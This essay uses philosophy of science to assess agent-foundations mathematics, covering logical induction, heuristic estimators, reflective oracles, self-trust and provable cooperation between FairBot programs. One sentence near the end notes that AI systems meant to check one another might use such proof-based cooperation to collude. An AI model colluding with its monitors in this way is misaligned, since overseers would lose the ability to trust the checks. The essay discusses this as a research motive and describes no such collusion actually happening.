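These limits matter less for a theoretical ideal than they would for a tool. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, offers logical induction as a way for a program that has not yet found a proof to have some confidence that another program will cooperate. But a proof that the prices are eventually good gives no assurance about a decision on any particular day.

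### Heuristic estimators

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) also began with a list of desiderata for reasoning about unproved mathematics, but they have not found anything that satisfies it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* studies the rough arguments that mathematicians use when they can't find a proof. For example, the chance that a random number up to N is prime is about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes differing by 2 up to N.

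This kind of argument is open to revision. Applied to x and x + 1, it also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, until we account for one of the two numbers always being even. For x and x + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. A logical inductor learns from which sentences turn out to be true, whereas a heuristic estimator would evaluate the arguments it receives. They list six properties that it should have:

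- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and the same holds for multiples.
- If it receives a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimate.
- If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

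The requirements about irrelevant arguments and products are only informal, but the full list still rules out some candidates, such as the estimator that takes the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more than that. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) add up to 1, but this estimator gives ½ for each, a total of 2.

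Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They left out one attractive property, that every further argument should improve the estimate, because they expected that even valid arguments would sometimes make an estimate worse.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. Before seeing the proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90, because it has no reason to expect a change in either direction.

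This resembles the self-trust of a logical inductor, but it is much easier to satisfy trivially. An estimator could recognise questions about its own later estimates and repeat its current one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues noticed this loophole, which makes the desired result true by stipulation, as Baltzer's definition of a polyhedron does. They therefore also considered requiring the estimator's errors to average out over a range of actual problems. In one test case, they proved that calculating an estimator of a simple form that meets this standard is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

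Their estimator was still hypothetical in 2024. Logical induction could also have ended as a list of reasonable requirements that nothing met.

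## Research programmes in mathematics without predictions

Garrabrant and colleagues met most of the requirements on their list, while nobody has yet met all of those for heuristic estimators. How much credit a field deserves for meeting requirements may depend on where the requirements came from. Lakatos's 1970 standard can't settle this, because under it a field earns credit only by predicting new facts about the world. Lakatos hoped to bring his later ideas back to mathematics (Corfield, *Beyond the methodology of mathematical research programmes*, 2003), but he died in 1974 without doing so. Other philosophers have since looked for a mathematical substitute for successful prediction.

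### Von Neumann's warning and Hilbert's test

Michael Hallett's two-part *Towards a theory of mathematical research programmes* (1979) was an influential attempt to develop a theory of research programmes for mathematics. Molick explains in *Lakatos's Methodology and its Application to Logic Research Programs* (2026) that Hallett distinguished two traditions in how mathematicians judge theories, one that values fresh ideas from experience and one that values solved problems.

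John von Neumann, who worked on quantum mechanics and early computers as well as pure mathematics, represented the first tradition. In a 1947 essay, he warned that a branch of mathematics that moves far from its empirical source faces "very grave dangers" and drifts towards art for art's sake. He admitted that abstract fields such as modern algebra had made great advances, but thought a stagnating field often needs new ideas from outside mathematics.

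This standard gives some reason to worry about agent foundations, because one series of its problems has moved further with each step from any machine that someone might build. The puzzle about trusting a successor came from thinking about real AI systems. A proposed solution to that puzzle led to the procrastination paradox, which led to Fallenstein's sound chain of theories.

Distance from experience is not a reliable sign of trouble, though. Around 200 BC, Apollonius of Perga studied ellipses and the other curves that a plane cuts from a cone. Kepler announced in 1609 that planets move in ellipses, and Corfield notes that Newton and his followers could use Apollonius's geometry to model the solar system. This example may be unrepresentative, since people tend to forget the abstract theories that nobody found a use for.

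David Hilbert gave the best-known statement of the other tradition in *On the infinite*, a lecture he published in 1926: "The acid test of a new theory is its ability to solve problems". He meant long-known problems that the theory was not expressly designed to solve. His example was Georg Cantor's theory of infinite numbers, which had helped with old problems in analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus.

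Hilbert's test keeps the risk that made Halley's prediction impressive. An old problem's answer doesn't depend on the new theory, so the theory may not help to solve it. Some mathematical tests closely resemble empirical predictions. Corfield points out that physical theories now gain credibility from correct mathematical predictions. In 1991, for example, physicists used string theory to predict that a certain six-dimensional space contains 317,206,375 curves of a particular kind. Two mathematicians had calculated 2,682,549,425. They then found a mistake in their computer program, and the corrected figure agreed with the physicists'. The prediction could have failed, even though checking it required no observation.

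### Hallett's criterion

Hallett sided with Hilbert, because many mathematical theories have flourished for long periods without new ideas from experience. But he saw two faults in Hilbert's test. A theory may solve only part of a problem, and it may solve a problem that arose after the theory did. He therefore treated the test as a minimal requirement and revised it. In Molick's statement of the revised version, a new theory T₂ is progress over its predecessor T₁ if and only if there is a problem that meets three conditions:

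1. Mathematicians use T₂ in solving the problem, and T₁ did not solve it.
2. The problem is not of T₂'s own making.
3. The people who constructed T₂ did not use the statement that solves the problem.

The history of prime numbers illustrates the first condition. In the 1790s Carl Friedrich Gauss and Adrien-Marie Legendre guessed roughly how many primes there are up to any large number. Nobody proved the guess until 1896, when Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin did so using complex analysis, the calculus of numbers that involve √−1. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof without complex analysis in 1949, but the example still holds, because the condition concerns only what the earlier theory had solved by 1896.

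A new proof of an old result doesn't meet the condition. In 1874 Cantor proved that some real numbers solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, by showing that there are too many real numbers for all of them to be solutions. The argument is striking, but Joseph Liouville had already constructed such numbers in 1844.

A partial solution counts as progress. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Around 1850 Ernst Kummer used his theory of "ideal numbers" to prove this for every odd prime n below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. The full theorem was not proved until the 1990s.

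The second condition excludes the *continuum hypothesis*, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Nobody could have asked whether this was true before Cantor defined the sizes of infinite sets, so an answer would not show that his theory improved on what came before. But the orbits of the planets meet the condition as a problem for Apollonius's geometry, even though Kepler discovered their shape about 1,800 years later. Hilbert's wording leaves out cases like this, where the problem was not already known when the theory was developed.

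The third condition prevents people from assuming the answer. Someone who introduces a new number i and stipulates that i² = −1 has not discovered that x² = −1 has a solution. But complex numbers also settle questions that have no such answer built in. In 1702 Gottfried Leibniz, who wanted to integrate certain fractions, thought that expressions like x⁴ + 1 could not be factorised using only real numbers. Complex numbers provide four solutions of x⁴ + 1 = 0, and pairing them up gives

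x⁴ + 1 = (x² + √2·x + 1)(x² − √2·x + 1).

The same method factorises every polynomial with real coefficients into real factors of degree one or two, and nobody used that fact to define i.

### Counting theorems or judging aims

Hallett's criterion compares a theory with one predecessor. In a 1991 book, Teun Koetsier assessed larger units that he called research traditions. According to Paseau's *What the foundationalist filter kept out*, Koetsier, roughly speaking, measured a tradition's progress by how many significant theorems and conjectures it produced.

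Corfield objects that this leaves out progress made by reorganising existing work or by inventing techniques for problems other than proving theorems, such as solving a new class of differential equations. Paseau replies that a new technique brings with it many theorems about the solutions, and that a reorganisation may be valuable only because it leads to more general theorems.

Paseau may be right about the long run, but the theorems can come much later than the technique. *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* discusses examples from the mathematician Yehuda Rav, who argued that proofs contain methods that don't appear in the theorems they prove. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture haven't succeeded, but they produced sieve methods that mathematicians now use widely. Cantor's diagonal argument became a model for some of Gödel's and Alfred Tarski's most famous proofs decades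 later. Anyone counting theorems in Cantor's lifetime would have missed most of the argument's value. Koetsier's measure also depends heavily on the word "significant", because anyone can generate unlimited trivial theorems.

Corfield had a more basic objection to applying research programmes to mathematics. Lakatos's account requires separate programmes, each with its own core, but modern mathematicians constantly use ideas from one another's fields. Corfield thought clearly separate programmes better suited the "comparatively leisurely atmosphere of earlier centuries". Larvor adds that Lakatos designed his standard to judge any inquiry, from Newton's to Freud's, which makes it a coarse standard for mathematics.

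Corfield would rather look at what mathematicians are trying to achieve and how their concepts develop. He argues, for example, that Henri Poincaré developed algebraic topology to provide tools for other parts of mathematics, and not to prove particular conjectures. Paseau lists the five signs of progress that Corfield proposed. A progressive development:

- makes new calculations possible in an existing field, perhaps settling old conjectures;
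- connects existing fields;
- reorganises existing fields in a helpful way;
- opens up new fields that have a conceptual motivation;
- leads to successful applications outside mathematics.

Corfield's main example is the groupoid, which generalises the group, the standard mathematical tool for describing symmetry. He thinks groupoids do very well at reorganising fields and opening up new ones, but less well at calculation and outside application. Groupoids would get little credit for their main strengths under Hallett's criterion.

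Corfield's signs describe mathematical progress more fully than Hallett's criterion does, but they are harder to apply to a small field whose concepts few outsiders can judge. Researchers in agent foundations could sincerely report that logical induction had reorganised their field, and an outsider would have trouble checking this. Hallett's criterion relies more on matters of record, such as who posed a problem, when they posed it and what the theory's builders assumed.

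### Logics with their solutions built in

Molick applies Hallett's criterion to logic and concludes that it is too strict. His two main cases are logics that reject a principle of classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics.

*Intuitionistic logic* rejects the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement, either it or its negation holds. A famous proof uses this law to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let a be √2 raised to the power √2. If a is rational, it is an example. If a is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives (√2)² = 2, so that is an example. One of the two must work, but the proof doesn't show which.

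L. E. J. Brouwer, who proved the fixed-point theorem behind logical induction, objected to such arguments. In his 1907 doctoral thesis he began developing a view of mathematics as mental construction, on which proving that something exists requires constructing it. Arend Heyting and others later turned this philosophy into a precise logic, called intuitionistic logic, in which "not A" means that assuming A leads to a contradiction. Valery Glivenko helped answer the complaint that this logic was too weak. He showed that whenever classical logic proves a formula built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", intuitionistic logic proves that the formula's negation leads to a contradiction.

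*Paraconsistent logic* is logic without explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything. One motive for it is the paradoxes of set theory. The set of all sets that don't contain themselves both contains itself and doesn't, and in classical logic this contradiction makes every statement provable. Stanisław Jaśkowski and Newton da Costa developed logics in which some contradictions don't have this effect.

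Molick argues that in both cases the logicians built the solution into the definition. They wanted a logic without explosion or without excluded middle, so they chose rules that leave out the unwanted principle, which violates Hallett's third condition. Most such logics are also weaker than classical logic, so they can't prove anything new. Only a logic in which some classically invalid arguments are valid could easily qualify.

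By Molick's amended criterion, a new logical theory is progress if people use it in at least one problem that its predecessor did not solve, and if it also introduces a new intuition about the meaning of logical words such as "not" and "or". He thinks healthy programmes in logic alternate between introducing new intuitions and solving technical problems. In degenerating programmes, researchers run out of intuitions and applications, cannot solve the problems their own principles raise, and rely on ad hoc repairs.

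However, intuitionistic logic seems to pass the original test. As Molick himself mentions, logicians later found that proofs in intuitionistic logic correspond closely to computer programs. Computer scientists have used this Curry–Howard correspondence to build software that checks mathematical proofs. Brouwer didn't pose the problem of checking proofs by machine, and the solution played no part in his rejection of excluded middle. Hallett requires one suitable problem, which needn't be the one that led to the theory. The case for paraconsistent logic is less clear, since several of the achievements Molick lists recover results that classical logic already had.

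The amended criterion is also too easy to satisfy. It drops both conditions Hallett used to exclude made-to-measure problems and solutions, and Molick leaves it to logicians to debate whether a new intuition is ad hoc, though they may not agree. Graham Priest argued in 1989 that classical logic was degenerating, whereas Timothy Williamson defended it in 2018 by pointing to its success throughout mathematics. Weaver's theory of assertibility would pass the amended test because it offers a new idea of what justifies an action and handles the puzzle about the assistant. Almost any original definition that solves something would pass too. Hallett's version separates the three cases in agent foundations better.

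### The verdict on the three cases

**Reflective oracles** have the strongest claim. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 paper gave rise to the grain of truth problem, and by 1997 Nachbar had shown why it was so hard. All three were economists working on repeated games, and Christiano and Taylor did not work out the idea of a reflective oracle until 2013. Earlier classes of strategies were either too small to be interesting, like the grim triggers, or did not contain the best responses to their own strategies. The class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle avoids both problems. The solution is only partial, since it assumes that all the players share one oracle, but Hallett's criterion allows partial solutions.

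Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano invented reflective oracles to address a problem close to Kalai and Lehrer's. Their 2015 paper, *Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory*, showed that agents who use the oracle to reason about one another play a Nash equilibrium without first having to learn anything about each other. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about that learning. The reflective version of AIXI, from the same year, came closer to their question because it can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

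A strict reader of Hilbert might therefore give the oracle less credit because it was designed with the problem in mind. But Hallett's third condition depends only on whether the inventors used the statement that solves the problem, not on what they hoped for. It is hard to see how they could have used it, since Leike and colleagues still hadn't formulated it correctly in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, who eventually proved it, did revise the definition of the oracle, but only to allow more than two actions.

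**Logical induction** passes less clearly. Garrabrant and colleagues built it to deal with uncertainty about mathematics, so it would fail Hilbert's test on that general problem. A more specific problem is what odds to give on a remote digit of π, a kind of question Leonard Savage discussed in 1967. Demski's 2012 algorithm is a fair choice of predecessor, and its guarantee of coherence in the limit doesn't usefully constrain such odds before someone calculates the digit. A logical inductor's prices approach 10% if no efficient method can predict the digits. The definition mentions traders and prices but not frequencies, so it doesn't assume this result. But Garrabrant and colleagues already wanted such a result when they were looking for a definition, and Hallett's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as using the result.

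**The work on self-trust** is harder to judge. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed the problem of approving an equally capable successor, and the later proposals all try to solve it or a similar problem. Demski and colleagues' theorem about choosing one action at a time does badly on the third condition, because its assumption of Policy Coordination nearly states the conclusion. Weaver's best result solves puzzles he devised himself about assistants. Fallenstein's sound chain does better. It avoids the false theorems of the 2013 chain, Fallenstein proved its soundness rather than assuming it, and the problem came from the earlier theory rather than the new one. It counts as progress if Hallett's criterion is taken literally.

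### Problems of a field's own making

That last verdict shows a gap in the criterion. Suppose one theory creates a problem, a second solves it and creates another, and a third solves that. Each new theory meets the criterion because it solves a problem that its predecessor created. The series could continue for decades without helping to answer any question that people outside the field had. Lakatos made much the same complaint about Carnap's papers on coloured balls. Critics of agent foundations could object that researchers who set their own problems can always solve some of them.

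The obvious remedy is to apply the second condition to the field as a whole and require at least one solved problem to come from outside it. Reflective oracles and logical induction still pass, but the work on self-trust so far does not. Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, provides a related problem from outside the field. A theorem about self-trust would count if it showed when such a machine could safely accept more rewrites.

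This stricter reading requires a field to have succeeded on at least one problem from outside it, which leaves room for pure mathematics, where people often work on problems that their own field created. Around 1830, Évariste Galois used groups to explain which polynomial equations have solutions in terms of roots, a question that algebraists had studied for centuries. Group theorists later spent decades on a problem from within their field, classifying the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, and hardly anyone would deny that this was progress.

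The objection also exaggerates how easy it is for researchers to solve problems they set themselves. Christiano and colleagues chose the six properties they wanted in a heuristic estimator and still couldn't find an estimator with all of them. Sawin and Demski proved that no program could meet a set of requirements that researchers had found attractive. After more than a decade of work on self-trust, nobody has a fully satisfying theorem about an agent that approves another agent equal to itself.

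A field can replace a hard problem with an easier one. Weaver's clearest success concerns assistants that only prove things, and Demski and colleagues moved from proof to probability. Both changes were made for good reasons, but each made success easier without answering the original question. Researchers therefore have reason to check whether a theorem answers the question they started with, and the theorems about self-trust mostly do not.

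Even when problems come from outside, researchers have some choice among them. Philosophers and statisticians have suggested many properties that rational beliefs should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues already had their algorithm when they chose among these properties, although they didn't choose only favourable ones. Corfield's point about the unity of mathematics raises a further difficulty, since it isn't obvious whether Good and Savage were outsiders to the study of logical uncertainty or its founders. The grain of truth problem avoids both difficulties because economists had already named it, worked on it and published proofs that certain kinds of solution were impossible.

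Hallett's criterion has no deadline, so the verdict on self-trust could change if somebody finds an outside use for the theorems. The criterion can therefore justify withholding credit from a theory, but never rejecting it for good. Someone deciding now whether to fund more work on self-trust would need other grounds.

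## Built-in properties and unanticipated consequences

Under Hallett's criterion, a solution doesn't count in a theory's favor if the theory's builders assumed it, but the criterion doesn't settle whether a property counts if they wanted it and never assumed it. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for sensible probabilities for distant digits of π while they were looking for a definition, and the definition they found implies such probabilities without referring to them. Philosophers of science similarly disagree about whether a fact can support a theory whose author already knew it.

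### Three accounts of a novel fact

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, moves slowly round the sun. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that it moves about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) per century more than Newtonian mechanics could explain. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the unexplained amount from general relativity.

Popper, and Lakatos in 1970, counted a fact as novel only if people did not know it, or expected the opposite, when the theory appeared. By that standard, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit does not support general relativity, because it was already known, although most physicists think it was among the best evidence Einstein had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes that the standard makes confirmation depend implausibly on dates. If astronomers had not measured Mercury's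 orbit accurately until 1920, the anomaly would have counted as support.

Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that guided the construction of the theory. His example was Mercury's orbit, which Einstein did not use to build general relativity. Michael Gardner later pointed out that a fact can be part of the problem without being used to build the theory. Einstein certainly wanted to explain Mercury's orbit, since in 1913 he and Michele Besso had calculated its shift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43. The orbit therefore counts as novel, as it usually does, only under the weaker condition that Einstein did not build the theory to fit it. Philosophers call this condition *use-novelty*.

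Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, explains why use should matter. A general theory often leaves some quantity open, and scientists quite properly use data to fix it. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find it, one can shine the light through two slits a distance d apart onto a screen at distance D, and measure the distance X from the central bright fringe to the next one. The wavelength is then

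λ = dX / √(X² + D²).

For anyone who already accepts that light is a wave, this measurement is conclusive support for one particular wavelength. It gives no reason to accept that light is a wave, because almost any value of X would have produced some wavelength. But once the wavelength is fixed, the theory also predicts what sodium light will do when it passes through a single slit. If that prediction is right, it supports the wave theory itself. Worrall adds that a fact can support the core idea by following from it so naturally that nothing has to be fixed beforehand. For example, Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky, and if the earth and Mars both circle the sun, this is what we should see whenever the earth overtakes Mars.

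Mercury's orbit shows the contrast. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier tried to save Newtonian mechanics by supposing that an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Vulcan's mass and orbit can be chosen to produce the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession that Newtonian mechanics otherwise leaves unexplained. The precession is therefore a reason to believe in Vulcan only for someone who already accepts Newtonian mechanics, and it doesn't support Newtonian mechanics itself. Le Verrier had earlier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers who looked for it found Neptune, but nobody ever found Vulcan. General relativity accounts for Mercury's precession with no adjustable quantity, so the precession supports the theory's core.

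On Worrall's account, whether a fact supports a theory depends on whether anyone needed the fact to arrive at the theory. If Einstein had kept the figure for Mercury's anomalous perihelion advance, 43 arcseconds per century, on his desk, that would not weaken the case for general relativity, because he did not need the figure to construct the theory.

### From facts to theorems

In mathematics, a definition can take the place of a scientific theory. A desired property that researchers use to choose the definition then corresponds to data used to fit the theory. An *unanticipated consequence* is a theorem that nobody designed the definition to yield, and it corresponds to a novel prediction. Some properties fall between the two, as Mercury's orbit did for general relativity, because researchers wanted them but did not need them to reach the definition.

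Worrall's distinction suggests a practical check, which is to suppose that the researchers had not wanted the property and see whether any clause of the definition loses its purpose. Baltzer's definition of a polyhedron has no purpose if he did not want Euler's formula to hold. Logical induction requires traders to act continuously so that a fixed-point theorem will apply, and this clause would have no purpose if the researchers had not wanted logical inductors to exist. The existence of logical inductors is therefore built in. Calibration is not, because every clause keeps its purpose even if the researchers had not wanted it.

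The comparison with physics is weak in one respect. General relativity implied a shift of 43 seconds, and it would have been wrong if the true figure had been 60. A theorem about logical inductors cannot be false of logical inductors, so it counts in favour of the definition only if it could have violated some independent standard. Mathematicians had such a standard in one case from set theory.

### The case for determinacy

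In one kind of infinite game, two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, producing an infinite sequence. Before they start, someone fixes a set A of sequences. The first player wins if the sequence is in A, and the second player wins otherwise. The game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy, meaning one that wins whatever the other player does.

*A Brief History of Determinacy* (Larson 2010) explains that games with a fixed, finite number of moves are determined more or less by logic alone. Either the first player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to a win, or, if not, the second player can always reply so as to prevent that win. This argument doesn't carry over to infinite games. In 1962 Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed an axiom that all the infinite games are determined. It contradicts the axiom of choice,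 which most mathematicians accept, so set theorists later defended a restricted version that covers only a large class of definable sets.

Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. II*, reports that even supporters of this restricted axiom admitted it was not self-evident and argued for it from its consequences. The logician Donald A. Martin gave it "a status similar to that of a theoretical hypothesis in physics".

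One consequence is a lemma with a short proof, which Martin published in 1968. Say that one infinite sequence *computes* another if a program that can look up any term of the first can produce the second. A *cone* consists of all the sequences that compute some fixed sequence. Suppose that whenever two sequences compute each other, the set A contains both or neither. If the game for A is determined, then by the lemma either A or the set of sequences outside A contains a cone.

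1. Suppose the first player has a winning strategy, and write the strategy down as an infinite sequence s.
2. Take any sequence x that computes s. Let the second player simply play the terms of x in order, while the first player follows the strategy. The first player wins, so the resulting sequence r is in A.
3. Since x computes s and also supplies the second player's moves, x computes r. And r computes x, because x is every second term of r.
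4. So x and r compute each other. Since r is in A, x is too, and A contains every sequence that computes s.

If the second player has a winning strategy, the same argument gives a cone outside A.

The lemma makes determinacy look doubtful. It shows that if determinacy holds, any property that depends only on a sequence's computing power must settle down, meaning that above some level of power, either every sequence has the property or none does. One would expect some properties to keep changing. Martin recalled in a 1998 essay, *Mathematical Evidence*, that he thought he was about to refute determinacy. He looked for a counterexample among the many such properties he knew from earlier work, but in each case he could prove directly, without assuming determinacy, that the property settled down.

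In a 1975 paper, Martin then derived determinacy from the standard axioms for all *Borel* sets, which are built from very simple sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. *Martin's conjecture for regressive functions on the hyperarithmetic degrees* (2023) notes that this is enough to prove the result about cones for every Borel set. Bryant (2001), in *Borel Determinacy and Metamathematics*, describes a 1971 theorem of Harvey Friedman showing that a slightly weaker set theory cannot prove that result. Friedman constructed a model of the weaker theory in which some Borel set neither contains a cone nor is disjoint from one.

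This fits the translation very well. Nobody had asked for the consequence, it could have turned out false, and mathematicians checked it in special cases without using the axiom.

Determinacy also has a consequence that set theorists already wanted. They arrange definable sets of sequences in levels, each with two sides called Σ and Π. Certain useful properties hold on the Π side at level one and on the Σ side at level two. In the 1960s nobody knew what happened at level three. According to Maddy, more logicians, including Kurt Gödel, expected the pattern to keep alternating than expected it to stay on the Σ side. Yiannis Moschovakis had an argument for alternation that failed but seemed to him too natural to be entirely wrong. In 1967 John Addison described the conjecture in a talk, and about a month later he, Moschovakis and Martin had derived the alternating pattern from determinacy. Mycielski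 and Steinhaus had not needed the pattern to arrive at their axiom five years earlier, so it was, like Mercury's orbit, a wanted result that was not used to construct the theory.

A sceptic could still suspect that some incompatible axiom would have consequences just as good. Set theorists can sometimes rule this out, though physicists never can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* presents a theorem by Hugh Woodin that a short list of the welcome consequences implies the restricted axiom, so any theory that yields them also yields determinacy. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor has the desirable properties, but they don't show the converse, that anything with those properties must be a logical inductor.

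Even in set theory, some philosophers hold that good consequences make determinacy convenient but don't make it true. This objection matters less for definitions, which people can adopt because they are useful. But Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* that there is no sharp line between finding an axiom plausible in itself and finding its consequences desirable, and this worry also applies to definitions. If the same intuitions lead researchers both to a definition and to the list of properties they want from it, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

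### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem made it hard for agents to trust their successors, but it turned out to help agents trust each other in settings such as the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where both players normally defect.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can do better by replacing one of them with a different program. But the arrangement is fragile, because both programs defect if someone adds even a comment to one of them.

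FairBot is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Its choice depends on what the opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems that they should defect because each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider what two FairBots would do, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

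In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benya Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a proof that two FairBots cooperate.

1. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. This makes P true.
2. Step 1 is a simple fact about how the programs work, so the theory can prove it. In symbols, the theory proves □P → P.
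3. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
4. The FairBots therefore find their proofs and cooperate.

The agent that wanted to trust its successor also needed conditionals of the form □G → G. It could not have them without already proving G, and it needed them for actions it had no independent way to check. For the FairBots, the code supplies the conditional, and a proof of P is the desired result. Critch describes the failure of self-trust and the cooperation of FairBots as the same phenomenon. If the theory is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will.

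This FairBot may search for ever. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover it, because that theorem says nothing about the length of proofs. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch's theorem is that if the theory proves

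for every k, if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k),

then there is a threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k. If p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate, it follows that they do cooperate once k is large enough. The result extends to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, provided that they search far enough for an opponent with long code. One could be in C++ and the other in Python. How large k has to be is still unknown, and Levine lists it as an open problem.

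*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extends the argument to learning agents that can inspect each other's policies. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the theory of bounded programs in Lean. They refuted an example that Critch and two co-authors had published in 2022. They also settled a question the three had left open, which was what happens when FairBotₖ plays against a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

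Their answer relies on symmetry. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and every proof in their system into another proof of the same length. The result is the same match with the players swapped and each action reversed, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while its mirror image cooperates.

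Löb published his theorem in 1955 to answer a question about a self-referential sentence, so nobody building on it in 2014 could have fitted it to this problem. Cooperation between FairBots is therefore an unanticipated consequence of the theorem. FairBot's inventors did want their definition to have this consequence, since they were looking for a less fragile way to cooperate. They were also answering a difficulty in Tennenholtz's work, which began outside agent foundations. But the proof doesn't use unsound chains of theories, assertibility or Policy Coordination, so the result doesn't support any of the proposals for self-trust, even though several of the same people worked on both.

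### What was built in and what was not

The table sorts the main results by role. Some of the properties required beforehand were also built into the construction, but many were not.

| Case | Required beforehand | Used in the construction | Followed unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem and self-trust | An agent can approve an equally capable successor | Depending on the proposal: a theory that proves the next one sound, axioms for assertibility, or Policy Coordination | From the 2013 chain, the procrastination paradox; from Löb's theorem, cooperation between FairBots |
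| Reflective oracles | Answers about programs that use the same oracle; a basis for games between equals | Freedom to randomise at the threshold | Some reflective oracle is limit-computable; none can decide, for every program that uses the same oracle, whether it halts |
| Logical induction | The twelve desiderata it meets, including calibration, coherence in the limit and self-trust | Computability, inexploitability and continuous trades | Stable prices for sentences about their own price; no limits on the prices in any finite period |

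The most impressive unanticipated consequence for reflective oracles is limit-computability. The oracle's definition has no clause about how hard it is to approximate, and the first construction suggested that it might be far harder than it is. The equilibria that players reach with an oracle are less surprising, because the proof that the oracle exists uses a theorem closely related to the one John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist.

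Some unintended consequences are unwelcome. The theories in the 2013 chain proved that somebody would press the button when nobody did, and a logical inductor can set all its prices to 0 on any given day. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation between programs partly because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might use it to collude. Unwelcome consequences are the closest thing to a failed prediction in this kind of work. The procrastination paradox counted against the 2013 chain even though the chain still met every requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set for it.

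### Many properties from one criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion to give two of the properties they wanted. Ten more followed, all of them on a list of desiderata. Whether this shows that the criterion unifies these properties depends on how the criterion is related to the list.

The philosopher Marc Lange uses the notion of an *arbitrary conjunction*, which he takes from Nelson Goodman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a sentence that combines claims about what the sun is made of and the weekday of a certain date with the claim that 17 is prime. Confirming one part gives no reason to believe the others. A definition of a good reasoner as anything that is calibrated, coherent in the limit, non-dogmatic and so on would be a conjunction of this kind. It would meet the desiderata by listing them, without explaining why they belong together.

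By contrast, the logical induction criterion is stated only in terms of traders, prices and profits. The properties follow because some trader could exploit a market that lacked them. The rule for admitting traders concerns only their computing time and the continuity of their trades. So although the criterion could still be read as a conjunction, with one condition for each trader, one cannot simply add a trader to obtain a desired property. The properties follow from the core idea rather than from a careful choice of time limit, since a stricter limit would give weaker guarantees of much the same kind.

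The Dutch book argument and the idea of limiting the bookmaker's reasoning powers also supported the criterion before anyone proved that the ten properties followed from it. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that predicted facts seem to count for more than facts already known only because a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds such as these.

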